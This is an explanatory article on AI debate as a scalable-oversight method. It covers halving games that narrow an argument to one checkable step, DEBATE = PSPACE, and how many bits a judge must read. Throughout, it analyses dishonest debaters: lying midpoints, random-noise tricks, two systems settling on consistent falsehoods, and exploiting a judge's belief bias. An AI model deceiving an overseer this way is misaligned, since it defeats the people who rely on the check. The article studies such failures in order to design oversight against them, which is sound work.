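# Debate protocols that narrow a disputed reasoning chain to one checkable step

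## What does it mean to settle a long argument by checking one step?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work no person can check in full. Two AI systems take opposite sides on a question and exchange short statements, and a human judge decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Theorists have since developed a family of protocols, or sets of rules for the debate, in which one system defends a long chain of reasoning and the other attacks it. Each round narrows the dispute to a smaller piece of the chain until a single step remains, and the judge checks that step without reading the rest.

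Checking a single step is useful because AI systems now write very long arguments. In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page proof, drafted by one of its models, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who gained almost no understanding from the text. They still take the result to be correct because Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, accepted a formal version of it. A month later OpenAI released over 700 more papers on 372 open problems. Only 127 of those problems came with a machine-checkable proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so somebody has to read the papers on the rest.

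Outside mathematics, there is usually no program that can check an argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. A misplaced comma in such a document has cost companies and governments millions, and whether a passage is right depends on how people understand it. Paying experts to read an entire contract for each training example is far too expensive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves dozens of defensible choices and some unwritten rules, such as the one against computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly. The developer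 still has to judge it, because training works by rewarding good outputs, and rewarding a subtly bad argument trains the system to produce more of them.

One existing approach is process supervision, in which the trainer rewards a system for each reasoning step that a person endorses, not only for the final result. Ought, a research organisation that argued for this approach, wanted AI systems to break tasks down in ways people can follow, with direct supervision of the steps. Long reasoning makes this difficult because, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes, an expert must evaluate every step of every attempt unless a formal verifier can do so. Expert-level reasoning is also difficult to supervise. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that ordinary annotators have trouble telling a subtle error from a correct but unfamiliar step, so they may mark down valid reasoning simply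 because it is beyond their expertise. Debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras count as a kind of process supervision, addresses the problem of length by requiring the judge's approval for only one step.

### The players

One system, Alice, makes a claim and defends it, and the other, Bob, challenges it. The judge, usually a human, is trusted by everyone but has little time and limited knowledge. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and neither is rewarded for being thorough or agreeable.

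An honest Alice states only true things, and an honest Bob disputes a part of her argument only when that part is false. The judge cannot see whether a player is honest, so the reward is for winning. The protocol's designer therefore has to write the rules so that the honest player wins.

Protocols also differ over whether the debate continues after training. Irving and colleagues would end it there, and the trained system would give its answer without a debate. In the 2023 contract paper, Bob still checks Alice's output when people use the system. No human takes part in the debate at that stage, and the user accepts the output unless Bob points out a flaw.

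### A complete game

An eight-step calculation starts with 5, then adds 7, multiplies by 3, subtracts 8, divides by 4, multiplies by 6, adds 9, multiplies by 2 and subtracts 11. The correct running values are 12, 36, 28, 7, 42, 51, 102 and 91. Alice claims that the result is 103. The judge has time to check only one of the eight operations.

In each round, Alice must state the value at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. This splits the stretch into two halves, each with a starting and an end value, and Bob names the half he disputes.

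| Round | Disputed claim | Alice's midpoint | Earlier half | Later half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 1–8 lead from 5 to 103 | 7, after step 4 | 5 to 7 (true) | 7 to 103 (false) | Steps 5–8 |
| 2 | Steps 5–8 lead from 7 to 103 | 57, after step 6 | 7 to 57 (false) | 57 to 103 (true) | Steps 5–6 |
| 3 | Steps 5–6 lead from 7 to 57 | 48, after step 5 | 7 to 48 (false) | 48 to 57 (true) | Step 5 |

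After three rounds, the dispute has narrowed to step 5, where Alice has committed to 7 × 6 = 48. The judge calculates 42, so Alice loses.

In round 2, Bob could be misled into disputing the wrong half. The later half ends in 103, which is the wrong answer to the whole problem, but it contains no error. Each half is judged from the starting value Alice gave it, and the later half correctly doubles 57 to get 114, then subtracts 11 to get 103. If Bob disputed that half, he would end up challenging a correct step, and Alice would win with a false claim.

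Alice can change where her error occurs but cannot get rid of it. If she had truthfully said 42 in round 3, step 6 would have had to turn 42 into 57 by adding 9, and Bob would have picked that step. If the earlier steps really led from the start to Alice's midpoint, and the later steps from that midpoint to her result, then together they would lead from the start to her result, and the whole claim would be true. So if the whole claim is false, at least one half must be false, whatever midpoint she chooses. Both can be false. If she had said 30 in round 1, for example, neither half would have been true, and Bob could have picked either. The same reasoning applies to the false half in each later round, until a single false step remains.

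Li and colleagues prove that a wrong answer to a claim always comes with a wrong answer to at least one of its parts, whatever the kind of claim and however many parts it has. Their rules require Alice's answers to the parts to combine, by an agreed method, into her answer for the whole, and she loses immediately if they do not. If she answered every part correctly, her answer for the whole would therefore be correct too.

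If Alice is honest, she claims 91, gives 7 as the value after step 4, and gives the true value at every later midpoint. Every half she offers is then true, so whichever one Bob disputes, the judge will find a correct step at the end. Bob's task is harder because he must recognise when a half is false. In arithmetic he can redo the sum, but researchers have also found obfuscated arguments, which everyone knows contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate.

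### How the game grows

With 1,024 steps, the disputed part shrinks to 512 steps, then 256, and reaches a single step after ten rounds. A calculation of about a million steps takes twenty rounds. Each doubling of the length adds one round, and the judge still checks only one step at the end.

Such a split is called a decomposition, a way of dividing a claim into sub-claims whose answers determine the answer to the claim. Its width, q, is the number of sub-claims in each split, and its depth, d, is the number of rounds of splitting. Halving has width 2, so the eight-step game has depth 3. A decomposition of width q and depth d can cover qᵈ steps, so a debate can also be wide and short. Two rounds are enough for 1,024 steps if Alice divides each stretch into 32 pieces, but then she has to state 31 intermediate values per round and Bob has to look for the fault among 32 sub-claims. Theorists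 call the full written record of a computation its transcript, and halving a transcript of length T gives a depth of log₂ T.

Computer scientists used this kind of search before anyone applied it to AI. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes an earlier scheme in which two parties disagree about the output of a program. They search for a step before which they agree and after which they differ, and a referee, which is also a program, re-runs that step. Using a human judge complicates this, because the last step may be a question of meaning or fact that a machine can't execute.

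*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a software example. Alice submits a large pull request (a set of proposed code changes), and Bob reviews it. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input to show that the value is right. Bob disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library function (ready-made code from elsewhere), saying that the library function does not behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the production environment runs a different version from the documented one. The judge now has to look up a version number, which doesn't require understanding the pull request.

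Alice supplies only the detail that Bob asks for, not a complete argument for her code, and his questions don't cut the dispute exactly in half. If Bob is right about the version, the judge has found a real defect, but if he is wrong, the judge knows only that the objection he staked the debate on has failed. How strongly that supports the rest of the code depends on how well Bob chooses his objections.

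### The ideas from computing

Theorists measure each party's work by how it grows with n, the length of the question. Work is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so they treat polynomial work as feasible and exponential work as infeasible for large n.

Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how much less work the judge can do than Alice. Alice states how many primes there are up to some number of n binary digits, and how many are in the lower half of that range. Subtraction gives the count for the upper half. Bob names the half where her count is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half until one number is left. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. With n = 100, the game takes about a hundred rounds, although the range holds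 some 10³⁰ numbers. However, Alice must know the counts, and the best known method for finding them still takes time exponential in n. The first theorem about debate avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every question in a very large class called PSPACE.

In the prime game, the judge applies a test that a computer could run. No such test exists for contracts or research projects, so the theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers single questions. A procedure for checking a contract might then be a long list of instructions, many of them questions for the oracle, each about one passage. The transcript records all the answers, and a debate narrows it down to one of them. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 account, the debaters use what they learned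 in training to predict what a person would answer, and only the judge's questions go to an actual human and take up human time.

A working protocol is both complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest Alice defending a true claim wins, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that a dishonest Alice defending a false claim loses to a good Bob. Either is trivial to get without the other. A judge who always sides with Alice gives perfect completeness and no soundness, and one who always sides with Bob gives the reverse. The eight-step game has both in full, provided the judge can multiply and Bob can redo the sums.

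Human answers are less reliable than multiplication, and a person may answer the same question differently on different days. The 2023 definition allows for this by requiring only that Alice win with probability above one half when her claim is true and below one half when it is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these two probabilities. In prover-estimator debate, the two guarantees concern average payoff instead. An honest Alice can secure a certain minimum, and a good Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to little more than her share of correct answers would earn.

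## Why would checking one step justify believing the rest?

When Alice wins a debate over a long argument, the judge has examined one step and accepts the others unread. Four premises lead from that single check to the whole argument:

1. If a claim is false, at least one of its sub-claims is false, however Alice splits it.
2. Bob can find a false sub-claim whenever there is one.
3. Bob does better by disputing a false sub-claim than by disputing a true one.
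4. The judge decides the last step correctly.

If Alice's opening claim is false, at least one of its sub-claims must be false too. Bob can find a false sub-claim and has an incentive to dispute it, so the debate moves to it. This repeats each round until a single false step remains, which the judge checks and rejects. Since Alice loses whenever her opening claim is false, the claim must be true if she wins.

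The reasoning is valid, so anyone who distrusts the verdict has to distrust a premise. Even the premise that looks safest, that a false claim always has a false part, fails when the steps involve chance. It looks safe because true parts combined by an agreed method would give a true whole. But suppose Alice must simulate 100 tosses of a fair coin and reports 100 heads. Any toss can land heads, so Bob has no single toss to dispute, yet a fair coin would produce the whole run only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Irving and colleagues point out that Alice could do this in any simulation with random noise, by choosing noise that makes every step plausible but the outcome extremely improbable. The designer can repair the premise by fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, so that each step has only one correct result. Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn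 to play that version, especially in a chaotic environment.

### Why it matters that Bob chose the step

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and, as far as the judge knows, an even chance of containing one false step. If the judge picks a step at random and finds it correct, the chance of an error falls from 50% to about 49.98%, because a random pick would miss the false step 1,023 times out of 1,024. Now suppose Bob picks the step, and that when there is a false step, he would lead the judge to it nine times out of ten. If the step he picks turns out to be correct, the chance of an error falls to about 9%.

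The judge does the same work in both cases. The second check is stronger evidence because a capable opponent with something to gain looked for an error and found no better step to challenge. If Bob were unable to find an error, or had no reason to point it out, the judge's doubt would return to about 50%.

Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur who cannot evaluate professional moves can still count the score at the end, and a single game between strong players is evidence about the many lines of play that neither chose. If there had been a crushing reply to the opening move, a strong opponent would probably have played it. The same inference doesn't work for a game between two beginners, who could easily miss such a reply.

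Bob has to find the false part in every round, since one wrong choice can lead the judge to a correct step. His chance of failing therefore grows with the number of rounds. If an argument contains one error and Bob picks the right half 95% of the time, he reaches the error in only 36% of twenty-round debates. To reach it in 90% of them, he would have to pick correctly about 99.5% of the time.

### What keeps Bob looking

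The designer makes the game zero-sum so that Bob has a motive to expose lies. When one debater's gain is the other's loss, one of them is always better off exposing a lie they share. Irving and colleagues reject the alternative of rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, because nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward. Under that scheme, the two could settle on statements that sound consistent but are all false.

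Honesty could still break down during training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, Bob then forgets how to expose lies because he no longer meets any, and Alice goes back to lying and wins for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent such cycles by training each system against earlier versions of its opponent. The debaters must also be about equally strong, or Alice may tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using the same network for both sides meets this requirement.

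Irving and colleagues combine these conditions in their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they regard as something to test in each setting. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two systems with equal abilities and proper incentives, one of which is truthful. They find the reliance on truthfulness the most worrying. In the theory, though, the rules are supposed to produce honesty, because a system trained only to win should end up honest if lies lose. The objection therefore depends on whether lies do lose, and Chen and colleagues themselves trace it to the central claim.

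### What the judge has to get right

The judge's one decision has to be correct at least most of the time. One assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the kinds of question people will judge.

People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Alice could open with a falsehood that the judge already accepts. Bob's refutation might then depend on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge does not believe. Because a debate follows only one line of argument, Bob may have no other way to refute her. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, or training people to judge better. They say experiments are needed to find out whether people are good enough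 judges.

The rules can also make the last question easier. In a written proof thousands of pages long, Bob could object to a lemma, then to a result the lemma depends on, then to a definition behind that, and keep the dispute going indefinitely. Irving and colleagues prevent this by making him name the *first* mistake in the proof. By doing so, he accepts everything before it, and the judge only has to decide whether that lemma follows from what came earlier.

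### How much a debate can settle

The four premises don't establish how hard a question a debate could settle. Irving and colleagues answer this with a theorem that replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H. H can be any polynomial-time algorithm that reads the question q and the debate, then returns true or false.

With no debaters, H can settle only the questions it can work out for itself, which make up the class P. If Alice may supply an answer for H to check, the range grows to NP, the class of questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. For example, finding a clash-free timetable for a large school can be very hard, but checking a finished one is easy. Irving and colleagues say that direct judging reaches only NP, because a judge who checks an answer unaided needs the whole justification in a form they can follow.

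Adding a second debater, Bob, further extends the range of questions a judge can settle. A judge who asks for the best place to spend a holiday cannot easily check the answer "Alaska", because any other destination might be better. But if the judge can compare any two places, the debate needs only two moves. Alice names a destination, and Bob names a better one if he can. Alice wins only if her destination is the best, so nobody has to list the others.

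In the table, ∃x means "there is an x", where Alice chooses x, and ∀y means "for every y", where Bob chooses y.

| Moves | What happens | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| 1 | Alice answers, the judge checks | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | Alice answers, Bob objects, the judge decides | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | Alice and Bob take turns, the judge decides | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

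PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class is large because a computer can reuse memory but not time. In the prime-counting example, a program can test the numbers one at a time and store only the current number and the count so far, so it needs very little memory. PSPACE also includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulations that run for exponentially many steps, provided that a description of the simulated world at any moment stays polynomial in size.

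According to the theorem, for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge and a debate of polynomially many moves in which best play by both sides produces the right answer. Theorists write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, or even larger than P, but nearly all theorists believe it is.

### The proof as a game of alternating moves

In a small version of the game, x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. Alice claims that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which at least one of x and y is 1 and y differs from z. She sets x to 1. Bob chooses y, and Alice sets z to the opposite. Both conditions hold whichever value Bob chooses, so the claim is true and Alice can always win.

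If Alice instead has to choose z before Bob chooses y, Bob sets y equal to z and Alice loses. This is the correct result, because no single z differs from both possible values of y. In both games, the judge only has to put three values into the formula and check whether it comes out true.

Any formula of this kind is likewise true exactly when Alice, who chooses values for the "there is" parts, can win whatever values Bob chooses for the "for every" parts. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of debate by requiring that the honest debater can force the correct verdict against any strategy. Exactly one player can always force a win, because if no move by Alice works against every reply, then Bob has a reply that defeats each move she makes. With 200 variables there are about 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, but one play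 of the game takes 200 moves.

To complete the proof, Irving and colleagues use a textbook result that any problem in PSPACE can be turned into such a game. The result holds because the halving used in the eight-step calculation also works on a vastly longer one. A program whose entire state, including its place in its own instructions, fits in 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹. If it ran for more steps than that, it would have to return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. So if it ever answers "yes", it does so within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

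Alice claims that the program gets from its starting state to "yes" in that many steps. The game then goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the state of the memory halfway through. This is a "there is" move, since she claims that such a middle state exists.
2. Bob chooses the first or the second half. This is a "for every" move, since Alice's claim requires both halves to be right.
3. They repeat the two moves on the half Bob chose, which is now half as long.
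4. After 1,000 rounds one step of the program is left. The judge looks at the state before it and the state after it, and checks that the program's rules lead from one to the other.

Alice has written 1,000 states of 1,000 bits each, a million bits in all, to defend a claim about roughly 10³⁰¹ steps. In general, the debate's length grows roughly with the square of the memory, so it is still polynomial.

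Debate also cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with limited memory can work out who would win by playing through every possible debate in turn. It needs to store only the current debate and can reuse that memory for the next one. This takes exponentially long, but PSPACE limits only memory.

### Where the proof needs unlimited debaters

The judge does very little work in this game, but the debaters may have to do an enormous amount. To state the memory halfway through a run of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, Alice may have to compute 2⁹⁹⁹ of them. Bob also has to know the true state to tell which half is false. In the formula game, choosing a good first value may require looking ahead through every possible continuation.

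The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power because the honest player needs it. When the claim is true, Alice must be able to produce true midpoints, and when it is false, Bob must be able to recognise a false half. Extra power does not help the dishonest player, because the honest strategy works against any opponent.

Bob's unlimited computing power guarantees that he can find the false part, and the assumption of best play guarantees that he will dispute it. The last step is simple enough for an algorithm to check. A real debate has none of these guarantees. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take from it that, in principle, the judge's limited abilities need not restrict what the systems can learn to do.

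### Earlier versions of the same idea

The mathematics is decades older than AI debate. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) describes an imaginary computer, called an alternating Turing machine, that sometimes has several possible next steps. In an "existential" state it accepts its input if at least one of those steps leads to acceptance, and in a "universal" state it accepts only if all of them do. The blog Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2006) describes the machine as a game in which one player chooses the next step in existential states and the other in universal states. The machine accepts when the first player has a winning strategy. In a debate, Alice makes the existential choices and Bob the universal ones.

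Chandra and colleagues proved that an alternating machine running in polynomial time can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Their machine guesses the middle state of a long computation and then checks both halves, so it follows the same steps as the halving game. They also found that alternation moves every class on the standard scale up by one. With logarithmic memory, an alternating machine can solve everything in P, and with polynomial memory it can solve everything an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time. Irving and colleagues added the idea of training two AI systems to make the choices and having a person do the final check.

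In the late 1980s and 1990s, theorists studied games in which two provers with unlimited computing power argue opposite sides before a referee, who can toss coins and question each prover privately. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that such games can settle every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) explains that the games can settle no problems outside EXP.

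Feige and Kilian's games can decide problems beyond PSPACE because the referee can question each prover privately, whereas in debate both players see every move, as in chess. *Class Description*, an entry in an online catalogue of complexity classes, records that the games fall back to PSPACE if the provers can see all the referee's coin tosses. Private questions may not strengthen AI debate in the same way, because Feige and Kilian's proof uses a technique called arithmetisation, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes, and that technique does not carry over to a human judge.

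### Why the proof has to survive a human judge

Arithmetisation is best known from Shamir's 1992 theorem that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time judge can settle by asking random questions of one all-powerful but untrustworthy prover. In theory, then, one AI can do as much as two, so Bob seems unnecessary.

The proof replaces logic with algebra. "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the usual logical results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. At x = 3 and y = 5, "x or y" comes to −7. (The real protocol works with remainders after division by a large prime.) Alice then makes claims about polynomials that summarise the whole formula. If she lies, her polynomial differs from the true one, and a test at a random point will probably expose the lie, as Bob would in a debate.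 This works because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points. With polynomials of degree 10 and a billion possible values, a random point would miss the lie at most once in a hundred million tries.

At the end, the judge has to evaluate the formula at the random numbers, which is easy when the formula consists of known logical operations but impossible when part of it is a question to a person. A lawyer can say whether a contract is fair with a certain clause (x = 1) and whether it is fair without it (x = 0). She has no answer for x = 3, and no one can work one out, because nobody has the formula by which she judges.

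A proof relativises if it still holds when every party may consult the same black-box oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that the proof of DEBATE = PSPACE relativises but the proof of IP = PSPACE does not. No other proof of IP = PSPACE can relativise either, because theorists have shown that when everyone may consult an oracle that gives random answers, a single prover can no longer settle all the problems that a machine with polynomial memory and the same oracle can solve.

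Debate still works when the judge relies on an oracle, such as a person, because its proof doesn't depend on how the judge reaches an answer. In the formula game, the players choose ordinary values, and the judge consults the oracle only at the end, about a question that makes sense. In the halving game, the judge has to ask a person at most one question, the one where the dispute ends. Suppose a verdict depends on a million human answers and Alice has misreported one of them. A judge who questions only Alice has no efficient way to find the false answer, but Bob can point to it.

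According to Chen and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team therefore holds that a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it relativises. This is a rule of thumb, and Chen and colleagues have found restricted cases in which a single prover is enough.

In the oracle model, a correct verdict is the one the whole computation would give with people's own answers filled in, and the debate reaches it when both sides play as well as possible. If people would consistently misjudge a certain kind of contract clause, such a debate would reproduce their mistake.

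## How much of the debate must the judge read?

In the halving game on a program with 1,000 bits of memory, Alice writes a million bits, but the judge reads only about 3,000. Bob's 1,000 choices show the step where the dispute ended, and the two 1,000-bit states on either side of that step settle it. DEBATE = PSPACE leaves open whether the judge could read fewer, because it only requires the judge to work in polynomial time. Human time is scarce, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge must read.

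The question is a string x of n bits, and the correct answer is f(x), which is either 0 or 1. Alice claims that the answer is 0 and Bob that it is 1. They take turns writing, and then the judge reads single bits from the question or the debate, using each bit to decide where to look next. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still always give the right verdict when the honest player plays well. This number includes bits read from the question as well as the debate, but it doesn't depend on how long the debate is.

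Two methods give upper limits on this number, and both use circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between the question and the answer.

### Walking down the circuit

The first method adapts a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to study circuit depth. Suppose f(x) is (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), and the question x is 1000. The correct answer is 0, as Alice claims. An AND gate gives 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so Alice must name an input that is 0, and she names the gate x₃ OR x₄. To show that this gate gives 1, Bob must name an input to it that is 1. Both x₃ and x₄ are 0, so the judge reads a 0 whichever he names, and Alice wins.

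If x₃ had been 1, the correct answer would have been 1 and Alice would have had no winning move, because Bob could have named an input equal to 1 at each OR gate.

The judge reads two choices and one bit of the question, three bits in all. In a larger circuit the players go down one gate at a time in the same way, so DQC(f) is at most the depth plus 1. For a circuit 20 levels deep, the judge reads at most 21 bits, even if the circuit has a million gates. The method works badly for deep circuits. If a circuit for million-bit questions is a million levels deep, the judge reads about a million bits, which is no better than reading the whole question.

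### Pointing to one error

In the second method, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. In a circuit of 2²⁰ gates (about a million), 20 bits are enough to name any gate. The judge reads those 20 bits and looks up the gate in the circuit diagram, which everyone has. To check Bob's claim, the judge then reads Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs, which brings the total to 23 bits. For example, if Alice has written 1 for an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, she loses.

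In general, DQC(f) is at most log₂(size) + 3. When a gate takes a bit of the question as an input, the judge reads that bit from the question itself, so Alice can't misquote it. Bob may also name the last gate if Alice has written 1 there, because that concedes his answer. If he has no valid objection, any gate he names will pass the check and Alice will win.

If the true answer is 1 and Alice writes 0 for the last gate, Bob can always name a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. Her first wrong value, in order from the question, has correct inputs, so it can't follow from them.

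Bob's 20-bit address replaces twenty rounds of halving, but Alice has to write out the whole computation, where she would have needed only a few midpoints for halving. The amount the judge reads no longer depends on the circuit's depth. For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, the judge reads 43 bits, even if the circuit is a million levels deep.

### What a logarithmic amount of reading can decide

The paper's main theorem is that the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. O(log n) means at most some fixed multiple of log n. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the program a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the length of the question. The class includes this advice because each circuit handles only one length of question, and there may be no simple rule for producing the circuits for all lengths.

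One half of the proof reuses the trick of pointing to an error, but applies it to the judge's own computation. If a judge could decide a debate in polynomial time by reading all of it, then for questions of a given length, the judge's decision procedure fits into a circuit of polynomial size. When the debate ends, Alice writes out the value of every gate in that circuit to show that a judge who read everything would side with her. Bob names one gate, and the real judge checks it. If the circuit has nᶜ gates, the judge reads c log₂ n + 3 bits.

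With this trick, the judge reads far fewer than the 3,000 bits of the halving game. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, notes that a program with S bits of memory has a debate whose judge needs a circuit of about S² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 bits of memory, that is about a million gates, so the judge reads 23 bits and perhaps a few more for those factors. Applying the trick a second time would not help, because describing what a judge does with 23 bits may take a circuit of about 2²³ gates, and pointing to an error in that circuit would take 26 bits.

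The other half of the proof shows that a judge who reads so little can't decide anything outside PSPACE/poly. The judge's first read is always in the same place. The second is in one of two places, depending on the first bit, and the third is in one of four. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits could therefore look in fewer than 2^ℓ places. If ℓ = a log₂ n, that is fewer than n^a places, so a table of polynomial length can describe the judge's whole procedure and fit on the crib sheet.

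The debaters can also skip any round that the judge never reads. An honest player's later moves may depend on what the opponent wrote in that round, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the honest player assume the opponent wrote 0, work out a reply, and continue from there. This works because the winning strategy beats every opponent, including one who wrote 0. The remaining debate has polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge, and such debates decide only PSPACE/poly.

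### Why the judge cannot read much less

Counting the places the judge might look also gives a lower limit on the number of reads. Suppose the question is whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so the judge must be able to look at any of them. With 19 reads, there are only 524,287 places the judge might look, so at least 20 reads are necessary. If XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, are allowed, a circuit of 999,999 gates computes the answer. Pointing to an error in that circuit takes 23 bits, so the minimum for this question is between 20 and 23.

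More generally, a judge needs at least log₂ n reads to compute any function that depends on all n bits of the question. Letting the judge choose where to read at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this bound only to log₂ n − 3, or about 17 reads for a million bits.

The proof uses two questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. Alice debates as she honestly would on the question whose answer is 0, and Bob as he honestly would on the one whose answer is 1. This produces a single debate that fits both questions, so a judge who doesn't read the differing bit gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one. There is such a pair for each of the n positions, and a judge who reads too few bits will miss most of the differing bits. The judge therefore has to read the question as well as the debate, however good the debaters are.

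An older theorem seems to contradict this. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge tosses O(log n) coins and reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the question. But that number covers only bits of the debate, and the judge also reads the whole question. The judge may also accept a false claim with some small probability. And the players have to write in an error-correcting code, in which each bit combines many bits of the original message. A program can check such bits, but a person could not judge anything from reading one.

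### Is the number really about 20?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for a million-bit input the judge needs "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. But 20, which is about log₂ of a million, is the lower limit. How much the judge reads under their method depends on the size of the judge's circuit, which grows with the difficulty of the problem. The table takes n to be a million and uses Drucker's estimate without its logarithmic factors.

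| Memory the problem needs | Gates in the judge's circuit | Bits to name a gate | Bits read in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ bits | n² = 10¹² | 40 | 43 |
| 10⁹ bits | n³ = 10¹⁸ | 60 | 63 |
| 10¹² bits | n⁴ = 10²⁴ | 80 | 83 |

The total is about 20 only when the circuit doesn't have many more than n gates. Drucker mentions one important case where the circuit grows only in proportion to n, the formula game with its "there is" and "for every" moves. Even there, ten gates per bit of the question would raise the total to 27.

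A counting argument shows that no cleverer method could bring 63 down to 20 in general. Every yes-or-no function of 64 bits has a circuit of fewer than 2⁶⁰ gates (roughly n³ when n is a million), and there are 2^(2⁶⁴) such functions. A judge who reads at most 50 bits has fewer than 2^(2⁵⁶) possible procedures, and each procedure gives the right verdicts for only one function. Nearly all of these functions therefore need more than 50 reads.

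Showing this for a specific problem is much harder, because a problem in NP that needed log₂ n + 6 reads (26 for a million bits) would also need a circuit of at least 8n gates. The best lower bounds for specific functions are about 5n for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, according to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026), and about 4n for circuits that allow any two-input gate. Yianni and Allahyar (2026) credit the 4n bound to Mishra and Santhanam in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*.

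The judge still has little to read. Doubling the circuit adds one bit, and 63 bits is less than a line of text. The claim is wrong to say "regardless" because the amount does grow with the circuit.

### What the count leaves out

DQC does not measure the debaters' work. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, the honest player still needs unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the logarithmic count still holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

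The count also leaves out the length of what Alice writes. For the judge to read only 63 bits about a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates, she has to write 10¹⁸ values, which would fill 125,000 one-terabyte disks. Bob has to search these values for a faulty one.

The most important omission for AI safety is the difference between reading a bit and making a judgement. Of the 23 bits in the first example, 20 are an address. The judge copies the address, works out where the gate's inputs are, and applies one rule of logic. A short program could do all of this without a person.

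A debate needs a person's judgement when a step is a question of meaning, such as whether a contract clause is fair. Alice can't break a lawyer's judgement into gates, so the lawyer's answer has to be a single gate with the whole clause as its input. If the clause is 2,000 characters long, at 8 bits each, the judge reads 16,000 bits of text, 1 bit for Alice's claimed answer, and 20 bits for Bob's address. The total is 16,021 bits with one human judgement, compared with 23 bits when none is needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions to people would change the total. These counts also leave out the lawyer's time, which could be a minute or a week.

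## What if the debaters have limited computing power?

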